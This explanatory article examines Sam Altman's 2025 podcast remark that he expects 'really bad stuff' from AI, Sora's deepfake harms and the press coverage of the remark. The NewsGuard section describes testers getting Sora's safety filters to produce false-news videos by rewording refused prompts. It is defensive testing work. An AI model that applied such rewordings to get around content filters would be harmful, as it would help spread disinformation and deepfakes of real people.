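# Sam Altman's 2025 remark "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology"

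## What Altman said on the a16z podcast

In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said of artificial intelligence, "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology." He was a guest on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and one of the hosts had just asked how his thinking on AI safety had changed. In the same sentence as that remark, Altman pointed out that earlier technologies had also led to bad things. He then said that society would develop guardrails, a loose term for the rules, norms and technical limits that keep a technology's harms in check.

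a16z released the episode, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, on 8 October 2025. The hosts were a16z cofounder Ben Horowitz and general partner Erik Torenberg. The spoken introduction dates the conversation to "yesterday", so it was probably recorded on 7 October, one week after OpenAI launched its video app Sora. The hosts returned to Sora several times.

### Altman, OpenAI and the firm that interviewed him

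According to the World Economic Forum's *Sam Altman* profile, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups, from 2014 to 2019, and cofounded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015. OpenAI is best known for its chatbot, ChatGPT. Torenberg said during the interview that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million the following March. The company's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level or above.

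Sora 2, the model behind the app, generates video with matching speech and sound effects. OpenAI released both on 30 September 2025, and its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the advance to GPT-3.5, the language model that powered the first ChatGPT. The app was free and invitation-only, and was at first available on iPhones in the United States and Canada. Users made short clips and shared them in a feed. With a feature called cameo, they could record their face and voice once and decide who could put them into videos. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) called the app OpenAI's biggest attempt so far to turn its AI tools into a social product. OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026.

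a16z already had money in OpenAI when it invited Altman on. The firm took part in the $8.3 billion round that OpenAI raised in the summer of 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, as Smith (2025), in *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*, reported two months before the interview. The investment firm Dragoneer led that round with $2.8 billion, and a16z was one of a long list of other participants. The tie grew closer afterwards. McCormick, in *The Power Brokers*, a friendly profile that a16z ran in its own newsletter, counted OpenAI among the firm's holdings, and in March 2026 a16z was one of several investors that led a $122 billion round alongside SoftBank. Listeners got only a general warning about any of this. a16z closes the episode's notes with the statement that the firm and its affiliates "may maintain investments in the companies discussed",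 without naming OpenAI.

a16z is an investor in OpenAI, and the tone of the podcast was warm throughout. Horowitz told Altman he had never seen anyone else go from investing to running a company and make it work. Neither host asked Altman what bad stuff he had in mind, and the firm's stake may be part of the reason, though it doesn't show whether he meant the remark.

### The question and the answer

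The safety question came out of an exchange about AGI. Torenberg said that people on X seemed less preoccupied with AGI than they had been around the publication of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, and asked whether they were right. Altman replied that AGI would come and would "go whooshing by". He had used the same verb earlier for the Turing test, under which a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a person in conversation. He said that the test had seemed impossibly far off for decades, then machines passed it, the world "freaked out" for a week or two, and everything went on as before.

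He expected something similar of AGI. He said the world would change less than one would think it should, because people and societies adapt far better than they get credit for, and that the process would be "more continuous than we thought". Horowitz suggested that it would not be the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI progress outpaces human understanding, and Altman agreed.

Altman had admitted earlier in the interview that he had been wrong about vertical integration, the question of whether a company should build its own supply chain instead of buying from others. Torenberg now asked how Altman's thinking had evolved on AI stewardship and safety.

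The question gave Altman a chance to say he had changed his mind, but he began his answer with "I do still think there are gonna be some really strange or scary moments." He said the technology had not so far produced "a really scary giant risk", but that this "doesn't mean it never will". He was claiming only that the absence of such a risk so far is weak evidence about systems that do not yet exist, and he did not estimate how likely one is.

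He then turned from possible future effects to ones that might already be happening. He said it was "kind of weird" to have billions of people talking to "the same brain". Earlier in the interview, Horowitz had asked about ChatGPT's habit of flattering its users, and Altman had treated it as a design problem. He said OpenAI had naively assumed that billions of people would all want to talk to the same personality, and that the remedy was to let ChatGPT adjust to each of them. In his answer about safety, he presented the same fact as a possible source of society-wide effects that "aren't scary in the big way but are just sort of different", but he gave no example.

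Ten days after the likely date of the recording, Altman spoke with the economist Tyler Cowen. The summary of that interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, lists among its subjects why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than a deliberate takeover. So his concern about one brain and billions of listeners was more than a passing thought. The wording of his podcast answer, however, suggests that he meant something else by "really bad stuff". After describing changes that were merely odd, he turned to something worse: "But I expect, like, I expect some really bad stuff to happen". He said the cause would be "the technology", and that the same thing "also has happened with previous technologies".

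Horowitz interrupted Altman to say, "All the way back to fire." Altman said "Yeah" and finished his thought, saying that "we'll like develop some guardrails around it as a society". The answer, including the interruption, takes just under a minute.

### The recording and the transcript

a16z published a transcript with a note that it had edited the text lightly for readability, so it is worth checking whether the editing touched the sentence that later made headlines. It did not. The firm put the episode out again in February 2026 on a second podcast feed, AI + a16z, and a machine-made transcript of a16z's audio has Altman's words in the same order, down to the repeated "I expect". Only the commas differ. The software also credits Altman with the first two words of Horowitz's line about fire, which is what one would expect where two people talk over each other.

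a16z's editors did make small changes to the surrounding sentences. They dropped a stray "we" and tidied the start of the sentence about billions of people. The one nearby edit that might matter is in the passage on AGI, where the machine transcript has Altman imagining AI that does "crazy AI research" and the published version has only "crazy research". AI that improves AI is the usual starting point for worries about a runaway process, so leaving out "AI" makes his reassurance sound a little less bold than it was, unless the software misheard him.

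The passage has different timestamps in the two versions. In a16z's chapter list, "AI safety" starts at 25:04. In the February 2026 audio, Torenberg's question comes at 23:24.

### What the sentence leaves open

Altman didn't specify a harm, a date or a probability, and his only indication of scale was the word "really". "Expect" is stronger than "fear" or "cannot rule out", and it implies that he thinks bad things are more likely than not. But his forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong, because a wave of fraud or a catastrophe at any time would fulfill it.

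It is also unclear whether the "really bad stuff" is the same thing as the "really scary giant risk" Altman mentioned a few sentences before. His wording suggests that it is not. He used "doesn't mean it never will" for the giant risk and "expect" for the bad stuff, and people do not usually shift from one to the other about the same event within half a minute. On this reading, he described odd social effects that may be here already, serious harms that he expects, and a giant risk that he only declines to rule out. His comparison with earlier technologies also supports this reading, since the world has come through the harms they caused, though it is a separate question how far that comparison holds. If the bad stuff and the giant risk were the same, Altman would have said first that a giant risk might still appear and then that he expected it to, which would be a startling thing for the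 head of OpenAI to say in passing. This is an inference from a few loose spoken sentences, and Altman may not have separated these categories so clearly.

Altman also didn't mention Sora in his safety answer or refer back to his comment about video models that can "deepfake anyone", which he had made nearly twenty minutes earlier in reply to a different question. Retellings can easily lose the order of the safety answer. Çıtak (2025), in *Sam Altman*, for instance, led with the "bad stuff" and presented the "strange or scary moments" as a detail of it. Altman had started with the scary moments, then discussed the shared brain, and then got to the bad stuff.

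Altman made the remark and the prediction that AGI would go whooshing by less than two minutes apart. Both can be true, though they seem to conflict at first. A change may be gradual for the world as a whole and still include terrible episodes, or "moments" in Altman's word, for the people affected. Both statements reflect his confidence that societies would adapt, by getting used to AGI and by building guardrails around the harm. He didn't explain who would do the work in either case, or whether the guardrails would arrive before the bad stuff or only after it.

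### Regulation and China

Torenberg then asked which regulatory frameworks were the right ones to think about and which were not. In the audio, Altman makes two false starts, including an abandoned "I think the right thing to", before saying that most regulation "probably has a lot of downside". The published transcript omits the false starts.

He made one exception, for models that become "extremely superhuman capable". He said "those models and only those models" probably deserve some kind of very careful safety testing. Repeating a phrase Horowitz had used a few minutes earlier, he said he did not want a Big Bang either, and that one could see "a bunch of ways that could go very seriously wrong". This was the closest he came in the exchange to describing a danger, and it concerned a sudden leap in the most powerful systems. He hoped the burden of regulation would fall on those systems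 and spare "all of the wonderful stuff" that weaker models can do. He thought a complete clampdown in what he called the European style would be very bad.

The answer partly clarifies what "guardrails" meant. If new regulation should cover only extremely superhuman models, society would have to handle harm from weaker ones mostly through habits, norms, companies' own limits and presumably existing laws. The weaker models would include video generators like Sora 2 and the chatbot that billions of people might be talking to. Altman did not say how capable a model must be to fall under the rules, who would run the tests, or what should happen to a model that fails them. His rule also depends on what a model can do, but a fairly weak model may do a good deal of damage if enough people use it, which is close to his own point about the shared brain.

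Horowitz agreed and went further. He said one could imagine a future system that "takes off", improving so fast that nobody could keep up with it. But he thought regulators should wait until such a system exists or is at least close, because nothing of the kind was going to "pop outta your lab in the next week". He thought the industry had confused regulators on this point. Acting early would hurt the United States in particular, he said, because China would not accept the same restrictions, and falling behind in AI would be very dangerous for the world.

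Altman said "Extremely dangerous" twice. Horowitz added that it would be much more dangerous than failing to regulate "something we don't know how to do yet", and in a16z's transcript Altman answers "Yeah, yeah." Altman had proposed careful testing at the frontier, which is hard to do if everyone waits for the dangerous model to arrive before preparing the tests. He did not raise this difficulty, and Torenberg moved on to copyright.

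## Deepfakes made with Sora and OpenAI's case for releasing it

Altman did describe one kind of harm earlier in the interview, when he explained why OpenAI had released Sora. Torenberg had brought up complaints on X that the company was spending scarce computing power on a video app. Altman answered in part that the world would soon have to contend with video models that can "deepfake anyone", or show real people doing or saying things they never did or said. He thought it better for people to find this out early, and some already had in the week since the app's release.

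### How the app worked

Sora users typed a short description and got a ten-second clip with sound, which they could share with a few friends or post to a public feed. Field (2025) compared the feed to TikTok's endless scroll in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*, a report for The Verge. Other users could "remix" a clip by changing the prompt or adding themselves. Clips from the first week included a fascist SpongeBob and Jesus playing Minecraft, according to Michigan Public's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025).

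Real people were supposed to appear only through the cameo feature. To create a cameo, users followed a series of instructions on camera, a step meant to stop them from registering someone else's face. When OpenAI extended the feature to pets and invented characters, Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* listed the permission settings: "only me," "people I approve," "mutuals," and "everyone." Axios reported at launch that the app notified users when somebody used their cameo and let them delete the result. But these settings governed who could use a face, and 9to5Mac pointed out that users at first had almost no say over what others did with it.

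In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sora's head of product said the project started around 4 July, less than three months before the release. His colleague Thomas Dimson had not expected cameos to work at all, but once the team had them, they made up almost all of its internal feed. OpenAI gave its whole staff access to the app only a week before releasing it to the public.

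Altman let everyone on the app use his cameo. On launch day the most popular clip was reportedly fake security footage of him stealing graphics cards from a Target store and pleading that he needed them "for Sora inference", the computing that produces the videos. PC Gamer's *Apparently the most popular clip on OpenAI's new AI video app Sora* (2025) reported that it apparently came from Gabriel Petersson, an OpenAI researcher. The clip was an employee's joke about a boss who had agreed to let others use his likeness and could delete the video, whereas most of the people who objected to Sora clips over the next few weeks had given no such permission.

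### Safeguards at launch and the first complaints

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published on the day of the release, is the best record of the company's safeguards at launch. OpenAI blocked Sora 2 from generating public figures from text prompts, and from generating other real people unless they had consented through a cameo. It restricted uploads of photos showing people and did not allow video uploads. Software checked each prompt before generation and each video afterwards. Downloaded clips carried a moving watermark and hidden data about their origin.

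OpenAI also tested these filters on thousands of prompts that testers had written to get around them. The filters stopped 95.1% of unsafe output in the weakest category, violence and gore, and 99.7% in the strongest, self-harm. They stopped 98.4% of sexual content using a person's likeness. These are good rates against hostile prompts, but the app was soon producing almost seven million videos a day, according to its product head, and at that volume even a low failure rate can still mean many unsafe videos. The published results have no category for fabricated news or for harassment that involves neither sex nor violence.

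The system card also doesn't specify whether a dead person counts as a public figure. In practice, users could make videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI cracked down on such clips only after family estates and an actors' union protested, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI accused of 'consistent and dangerous pattern' rushing product to market* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025). ForkLog reported that Zelda Williams, daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

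OpenAI first retreated over copyright. At launch, film studios and other rightsholders had to opt out to keep their characters out of Sora videos. Within days Altman announced in a blog post, *Sora update #1*, that OpenAI would "let rightsholders decide how to proceed". He promised them controls like those people already had over their own likeness, including the option to refuse any use of their characters. On 5 October Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, announced that users could now attach written instructions to their cameos, such as a ban on political commentary.

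Protections for dead people came later. On 16 October, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s family announced an agreement to prevent "disrespectful depictions" of him while the company worked on better safeguards. Four days later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies.

RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) cited a civil rights group's finding that Sora's rules did not explicitly ban "targeted hate", and that this had helped racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos spread.

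### A test with false news

The most informative published test came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report that two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims from NewsGuard's database on 14 October, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse those. They entered each claim as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they tried up to two rewordings, such as replacing "ICE agent" with "immigration official".

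Sora produced a video for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson withdrawing the company's sponsorship of the Super Bowl, which Coca-Cola does not sponsor. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. It refused the other four claims, two of which were about medicine, and the analysts could see no clear pattern in what it accepted.

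The 80% figure is a rough estimate because the test covered only 20 claims. It measures how often Sora produced false videos on request, not how often people requested them. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's own results, since OpenAI had published no score for this kind of video. But OpenAI's usage policies prohibited misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and a company spokesperson told NewsGuard that the videos appeared to break them. In most of these cases, then, OpenAI's filters failed to enforce its policies.

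The ban on public figures worked better. Sora blocked requests that named Volodymyr Zelensky and thinly disguised requests for Donald Trump and Elon Musk. On 10 October the analysts got several videos of a man resembling Zelensky by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief", but the same wording failed five days later. OpenAI may have fixed the gap in between.

The watermark was weak protection. A free online tool removed it in about four minutes and left a slight blur. Altman had told reporters on 6 October that people were "already finding ways to remove it". Even with the watermark in place, many viewers seemed to believe three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters. The videos, which NewsGuard found, drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok.

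### Public Citizen's demand

By November the complaints had moved beyond celebrities. 404 Media reported a flood of Sora-made videos of women being strangled. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen then asked OpenAI to withdraw the model from public use. Its letter, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), is dated 10 November and was sent the next day, with copies to Congress. The demand covered the iPhone and Android apps, the website and the version of the model that OpenAI sold to developers. Public Citizen accused the company of "reckless disregard" for product safety and for people's rights to their own likeness.

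J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, wanted OpenAI to pause and to agree on firm limits with legal experts, civil rights organizations and democracy advocates before any new release. He told Ortutay and O'Brien that the agreements with King's family and Cranston were "all well and good if you're famous," and said OpenAI had a habit of releasing something and apologizing afterwards. OpenAI did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

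### The co-evolution argument

Altman defends the release with an idea he calls co-evolution, in which society and technology have to adapt to each other as they go along. "You can't just drop the thing at the end," he said on the podcast. He had made the case at greater length on 6 October, probably the day before the recording, while answering reporters' questions at OpenAI's developer conference.

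Altman assumes that convincing fake video is coming whatever OpenAI does. He told the reporters that OpenAI would not have the only good video model for much longer, and that there would soon be "a ton of videos with none of our safeguards". He told the a16z hosts that the result "will mostly be great", with "some adjustment that society has to go through". He thinks people won't start adjusting until they can use the technology, because they ignore warnings about it before then. He cites ChatGPT as evidence. OpenAI had talked about AGI for years, and people replied that it wasn't happening or that they didn't care, "and then all of a sudden they really cared." He expected video to affect people even more because it has more "emotional resonance" than text. So he argues that OpenAI should use its short lead to give society "a taste of what's coming" from a product that at least has some limits.

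Altman also thought video models would help OpenAI's research toward AGI, and he wanted some "fun and joy and delight along the way". But co-evolution was the reason he gave for releasing the model to the public at that point, and he told the reporters that he didn't "know anything else that works".

Peebles made a similar case when speaking to Sequoia Capital. He said OpenAI releases its technology in stages so that it is not "dropping bombshells on the world" after each breakthrough. He expected Sora to end up full of digital copies of its users, which would carry out tasks and report back, and he wanted society to get used to this and work out "the rules of the road" for it. Altman presents OpenAI as giving early notice of something that others will bring about anyway, but much of what Peebles wanted society to adapt to is OpenAI's own product plan, which makes the release look less like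 a public warning.

### How well the argument fits what happened

Altman had good reason to expect rivals. Peebles said that competing video models already existed in the United States and China. But if OpenAI's lead was only a few months, releasing Sora early gave society only a few months of extra practice, and if the lead was longer, people suffered harms well before they otherwise would have.

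According to CyberScoop, OpenAI held back the first Sora model until after the 2024 US elections because of worries about realistic disinformation, so the company evidently could delay a release when it thought the stakes were high enough.

The comparison with ChatGPT is also weaker than it sounds, because people who open ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine. Deepfakes do harm when viewers don't know what they are watching, and those viewers may learn nothing from them. Some viewers believed the pepper-spray videos despite the watermark, so seeing what Sora could do apparently did not put them on their guard. Sora may well have made other people more suspicious of video, but NewsGuard's test doesn't measure that.

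In Altman's favor, the public reaction quickly changed the product, and some of what OpenAI learned would have been hard to discover in advance. Altman told the reporters that he had expected users either to open their cameos to everyone or not to, and that the "in-between" feelings had surprised him. Many, he said, were happy to be in strangers' videos as long as they weren't made to say anything offensive. OpenAI introduced the written instructions for cameos in response.

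Much of the rest was foreseeable. Altman wrote in his launch post that he could imagine many ways to use the app for bullying, and the system card listed "nonconsensual use of likeness or misleading generations" as risks. King's family could have said before seeing a working app that it would object to degrading videos of him. Even if Altman is right that society needs early exposure, that doesn't mean the first version had to lack protection for the dead or limits on what strangers could do with a cameo. Branch made a similar point, calling these matters "design choices that they can make before releasing".

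OpenAI adapted Sora within three weeks for film studios, a famous family and a union with lawyers. But women who found themselves in fetish videos, and people who fell for a fake news report, had at most an in-app reporting button.

At the press session, a reporter asked Altman whether this amounted to "move fast and break things", Facebook's old motto. "Not at all," he said, according to Field. He added that users were mostly complaining that Sora was "way too restrictive". OpenAI was starting conservatively, he said, and would "find ways to allow more over time". The launch version did have real restrictions. But on the same day, OpenAI had begun offering Sora 2 to outside developers, apparently without a watermark. When reporters asked what safeguards would apply there, Altman gave no specific answer.

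### The end of Sora

The Sora app passed a million downloads in five days. OpenAI temporarily dropped the invitation requirement on 29 October and released an Android version in early November. By January 2026, however, Sora had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, one day after publishing a new overview of the app's safety measures. The web and app versions shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the developer version.

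OpenAI gave computing power and focus as its reasons for closing Sora. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson said the research team would continue simulating the physical world, now to advance robotics. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Altman told staff the closure would free up resources for the company's next models. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to competition from Anthropic and Google and an industry-wide shortage of processing power. Altman had said on the podcast that Sora would take only a fraction of OpenAI's computing power, though he also admitted that the videos were expensive to make and that the company had yet to work out how to charge for them.

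Altman's launch post had said that OpenAI would make significant changes to Sora if most users, looking back over six months, did not feel that the app had made their lives better, and would discontinue it if those changes failed. OpenAI announced the shutdown six days before the app was six months old and did not present it as the outcome of that test. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reported that the company also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney and dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by Sora videos were left without redress.

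## How the remark was reported and received

Altman's remark became a news story about two weeks after the podcast came out, when OpenAI was already being criticized for deepfakes made with Sora. Some reporters shortened the remark, others misquoted it, and they disagreed about what harm he meant.

### From the podcast to the headlines

a16z released the episode on 8 October 2025. Emre Çıtak reported the remark for the technology site Dataconomy on 24 October. Two other reports are undated but probably come from the same month. In TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s stark warning*, a digest of a few sentences, Sora 2 is an app announced "last month", which points to October. Kevin Okemwa of Windows Central called the interview "recent" and connected it with ChatGPT's new parental controls. It is not clear which outlet was the first to lead with the remark.

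Fewer outlets may have reported the remark independently than the number of headlines suggests. Çıtak and TelecomLive both said Altman "specifically" highlighted "the potential for" strange or scary moments. Two writers are unlikely to have chosen that wording separately, so one probably took it from the other, or both used a third report.

Okemwa seems to have worked from the recording. He credited an Instagram account for part of the passage on AGI and embedded the full video. He also quoted Altman as saying "crazy AI research", which matches the machine-made transcript. The match makes it somewhat more likely that Altman did say "AI", although automatic captions could have led Okemwa to the same mistake.

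The delay probably has to do with Sora. When the episode came out, the app was a week old and OpenAI was mostly arguing with film studios about copyright. By 17 October, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described Sora to Fortune's readers as an app "known for its deepfake videos of celebrities and influencers". Reporters who came across Altman's "really bad stuff" remark after that had an obvious example of it. They did not need one for his October 2026 statement that the world should accept some bad things from AI. Wheatley (2026) and Tangermann (2026) both made that statement their headline on 5 October, in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* and *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*.

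### Deepfakes or AGI

Altman never specified what bad stuff he expected, and reporters described it differently. In his opening sentence, Çıtak wrote that Altman expected "negative outcomes from artificial intelligence, including deepfakes". Okemwa put the remark under the subheading "OpenAI CEO says he expects AGI to cause scary stuff". The two articles would have given readers very different ideas of Altman's fears, because deepfakes were already circulating that month, while AGI was something OpenAI still hoped to build.

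Çıtak joined two statements from separate parts of the interview, and his readers could not have known this. He had some grounds for his version. Altman brought up deepfakes in the same interview, Sora comes first in the episode's title, and the app was major news that month. Çıtak also wrote "including", so he was not claiming that Altman meant only deepfakes, and they may well have been part of what Altman meant.

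Çıtak also cut the deepfake passage short. He quoted Altman's prediction that the world would have to contend with models that can "deepfake anyone", and correctly presented it as part of the case for releasing such models early. But he left out the next sentence, where Altman said this "will mostly be great". Without that sentence, Altman sounds reluctant to release the product, though he was enthusiastic about it on the podcast.

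The version in which Altman's remark is about AGI depends on a Windows Central quotation that joined his answers about AGI and about safety and left out Torenberg's question between them. Okemwa also wrote "this technology" where Altman had said "the technology". After a paragraph about AGI, "this technology" seems to mean AGI, but Altman had just been talking about the "same brain" that billions of people already use.

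Torenberg linked the two topics with the words "to that end", so there was some basis for reading the answers together. But Altman had just said AGI would change the world less than people expect. The Windows Central article says at the top that AGI "will reshape society before we're ready" and that readers should prepare for "sudden shifts". Further down, it says AGI will arrive "with surprisingly little societal impact", which is much closer to the interview. Okemwa added that Altman expected AGI within five years. Altman may have said so elsewhere, but he gave no date on the podcast.

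### How strong the remark was

Windows Central quoted Altman as expecting "some bad stuff", without the word "really". Nearly every widely used technology does some harm, so the shortened sentence is close to a truism. His actual remark, that he expects "some really bad stuff" from AI, is more surprising from the head of OpenAI.

TelecomLive made the remark sound more alarming by calling it a "stark warning", but made the harm sound less likely by writing that AI "could bring" really bad stuff, when Altman had said he expected it. It also described him as warning "against" it, which generally implies wanting somebody to prevent it, though Altman asked nobody to do anything.

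Çıtak used the word "warning" too, but it was less misleading in his article because he also reported that Altman dislikes most regulation but makes an exception for "extremely superhuman" models. The word is defensible, since a chief executive who tells the public to expect serious harm from his own industry is warning them, whatever his tone. But "stark" suggests a prepared message, and Altman made the remark in passing, in an interview largely about products, computing power and energy.

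### The comparison and the guardrails

Both Çıtak and TelecomLive ended the quotation before Altman's point that bad things had also happened with previous technologies. The words they quoted are accurate, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a cut. But Altman was saying that AI would do serious harm as other technologies had, and the shortened quotation could be read to mean that AI is a special case.

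Okemwa kept the comparison but garbled it, with Altman referring to "previous technologies and funding". In a16z's transcript, the words after "technologies" are "and I think", at which point Horowitz interrupted. Captioning software or a hurried listener could easily have misheard "I think" as "funding". The garbled phrase makes little sense, but some readers may have taken it as a comment on investment, since Okemwa's article opened with several paragraphs about Microsoft's billions. It also ends a sentence that Altman had not finished, as he went on from "I think" to predict that society would develop guardrails.

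Altman made his prediction about guardrails seconds after the remark about bad stuff, but no report quoted it there. TelecomLive left it out. Çıtak quoted it in his last sentence, after the material on regulation, and wrote that Altman "concluded" with it. Readers who stopped early would have missed the reassurance, and those who finished could have thought Altman was proposing guardrails as an alternative to regulation. That may be roughly what he thinks, but he had mentioned guardrails before anyone asked him about regulation.

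Çıtak also wrote that early releases let people develop norms and guardrails before AI tools become more powerful. This is a reasonable account of co-evolution, though Çıtak settles the question of timing, which Altman left open in his safety answer.

Okemwa's article paraphrased Altman as predicting that "the company, alongside society" will develop the guardrails to keep the technology from "spiraling out of control". Altman had said only that "we" would develop some "as a society". He did not mention control, and the paraphrase gives OpenAI a responsibility that he had not accepted in that answer.

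### Worries that Altman did not voice

The most serious errors are in Çıtak's paraphrases. He wrote that Altman had warned of a future in which much of the population leaves its decisions to "opaque algorithms that few people understand", and had acknowledged that people might stop trusting video as evidence. He also described chain reactions that could change politics, public information and communal trust faster than anyone could control. Altman expresses none of these worries in a16z's transcript.

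The point about video evidence is at least a natural inference from what Altman said about deepfakes. The chain reactions are harder to defend. Altman mentioned "weird societal-scale things" without giving an example, and Çıtak seems to have supplied some. But Altman called these things merely "different", while Çıtak described a catastrophe, something close to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems are doing.

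Readers would have to check the transcript to tell these additions from Altman's own ideas, because Çıtak placed them among genuine quotations. He quoted Altman accurately on "billions of people talking to the same brain" and went straight on to the chain reactions, as if explaining what Altman had meant.

Okemwa made a smaller mistake when he attributed the line "It won't actually be the singularity" to Altman. Horowitz said it, but Altman agreed, answering "It will not", so readers still came away with the right idea of Altman's opinion.

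A similar mix-up a few months earlier was more misleading. TechFinitive's *Five things Sam Altman said this week*, a humorous column about alarming Altman headlines, included the line "I get scared sometimes to use certain AI stuff" among his quotes. Fortune (2025), reporting on Altman's July interview with the comedian Theo Von, attributed the line to Von. Many people are nervous about using AI, but that admission would be newsworthy coming from the head of OpenAI. TechFinitive's columnist acknowledged that the quotes behind the headlines were "perhaps out of context".

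### Few named reactions

Hardly anyone seems to have responded to the 2025 remark publicly and by name. Critics could have raised an obvious objection by asking why a company keeps releasing a technology that its own chief executive expects to do serious harm. They could also have called the remark marketing, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, or an attempt to head off regulation by sounding responsible. Others could have given Altman some credit for candor. No prominent person appears to have made any of these arguments about the remark at the time.

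In a short question-and-answer section of his Windows Central article, Okemwa assumed that the comments were controversial. He wrote that "critics" thought it risky to adapt "in hindsight" to technologies that could reshape economies and governments, because some of the consequences might be irreversible. This is a good argument, and it applies directly to guardrails that people build only after the damage. But Okemwa named no critics, so his article is not evidence that anyone had raised the argument against Altman.

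Çıtak cited the Global Coalition Against Hate and Extremism, which had complained that Holocaust denial videos made with Sora collected hundreds of thousands of likes on Instagram within days of the launch. Çıtak did not present this criticism of Sora as a response to the podcast.

The closest thing to a reply is the November letter to Altman from Public Citizen, in which the group called Sora 2 "either inherently unsafe or lacking in needed guardrails". Altman had said that society would develop guardrails around AI, while Public Citizen thought that OpenAI should have had them in place before the launch. The two disagreed about who is responsible for preventing harm, but the group was criticizing the release of Sora and would have had the same grounds for doing so without Altman's remark.

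Sora may also explain the silence. Critics of OpenAI had videos to object to, some with identifiable victims, and a vague sentence from a podcast would have added little to their case. Altman's alarming quotes were also nothing new by October. The TechFinitive column had collected several from the summer, including one in which he compared his work to the Manhattan Project.

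## The comparison with earlier technologies and Altman's 2026 restatement

When Altman told a16z that he expected really bad stuff, he also gave a reason not to panic. Earlier technologies had led to bad things too, and society would develop guardrails. He left most of the argument unspoken, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Earlier technologies did serious harm.
2. Societies developed guardrails that reduced the harm.
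3. The benefits outweighed the harm that remained.
4. AI is enough like those technologies to follow the same course.

So AI will probably do serious harm, societies will probably learn to limit it, and AI will be worth having all the same.

Altman had made the claim about benefits before, though it wasn't in his safety answer. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he said AI could go wrong in many ways but argued that the benefits outweighed the costs. He said people work with dangerous technology "very frequently", according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ‘most important step yet’* (2023). A month earlier, he had told a Senate subcommittee that AI's potential was like that of the printing press, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI Could End Poverty*. In the same testimony, he pleaded with Congress for oversight.

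### Cars and road deaths

Horowitz offered fire as an example on the podcast, and Altman gave none of his own. Cars are a better test of the comparison because the United States has counted its road deaths for about a century.

Federal figures show about 13,000 traffic deaths in 1921, or 24 for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By 1966 the rate had fallen to 5.5, but people drove so much more that yearly deaths had risen to about 51,000. Congress passed two laws that year, one that led to federal safety standards for new vehicles and one that pushed the states to run road safety programs. Deaths peaked at nearly 55,000 in 1972. In 2019 there were about 36,000, and the rate was 1.1.

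Cars fit the argument fairly well. They did terrible harm, the risk per mile fell by about 95%, and hardly anyone wants to give them up. But the improvement took decades. Congress didn't act until 1966, 58 years after Ford began selling the Model T, and by then cars had killed more than a million Americans.

The rate had already fallen by more than three quarters before the 1966 laws. Better roads, traffic lights, driving tests, medical care and experience presumably all helped, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. Some of these were also regulation, but at the state or city level.

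The history of the seat belt is clearer. Volvo put the modern three-point belt into its cars in 1959, and federal rules required belts in new American cars from 1968. In the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. New York became the first state to require people to wear them in 1984, other states followed, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. A private company developed the most important guardrail, but most drivers ignored it until states made it compulsory. Altman's phrase "as a society" is broad enough to cover both the company's work and the state laws, but the precedent is awkward for him because he said moments later that most regulation probably has a lot of downside.

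The choice of examples also favors Altman's conclusion. Fire, printing and cars come to mind because people kept them. Asbestos and leaded gasoline were once new technologies too, and many countries later banned them.

### Where AI may differ

After each car crash, there were people left to learn from it. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this kind of learning cannot work for a disaster that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, because nobody gets a second attempt. Altman has accepted that AI might cause such a disaster. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* names two rivals among the other signatories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

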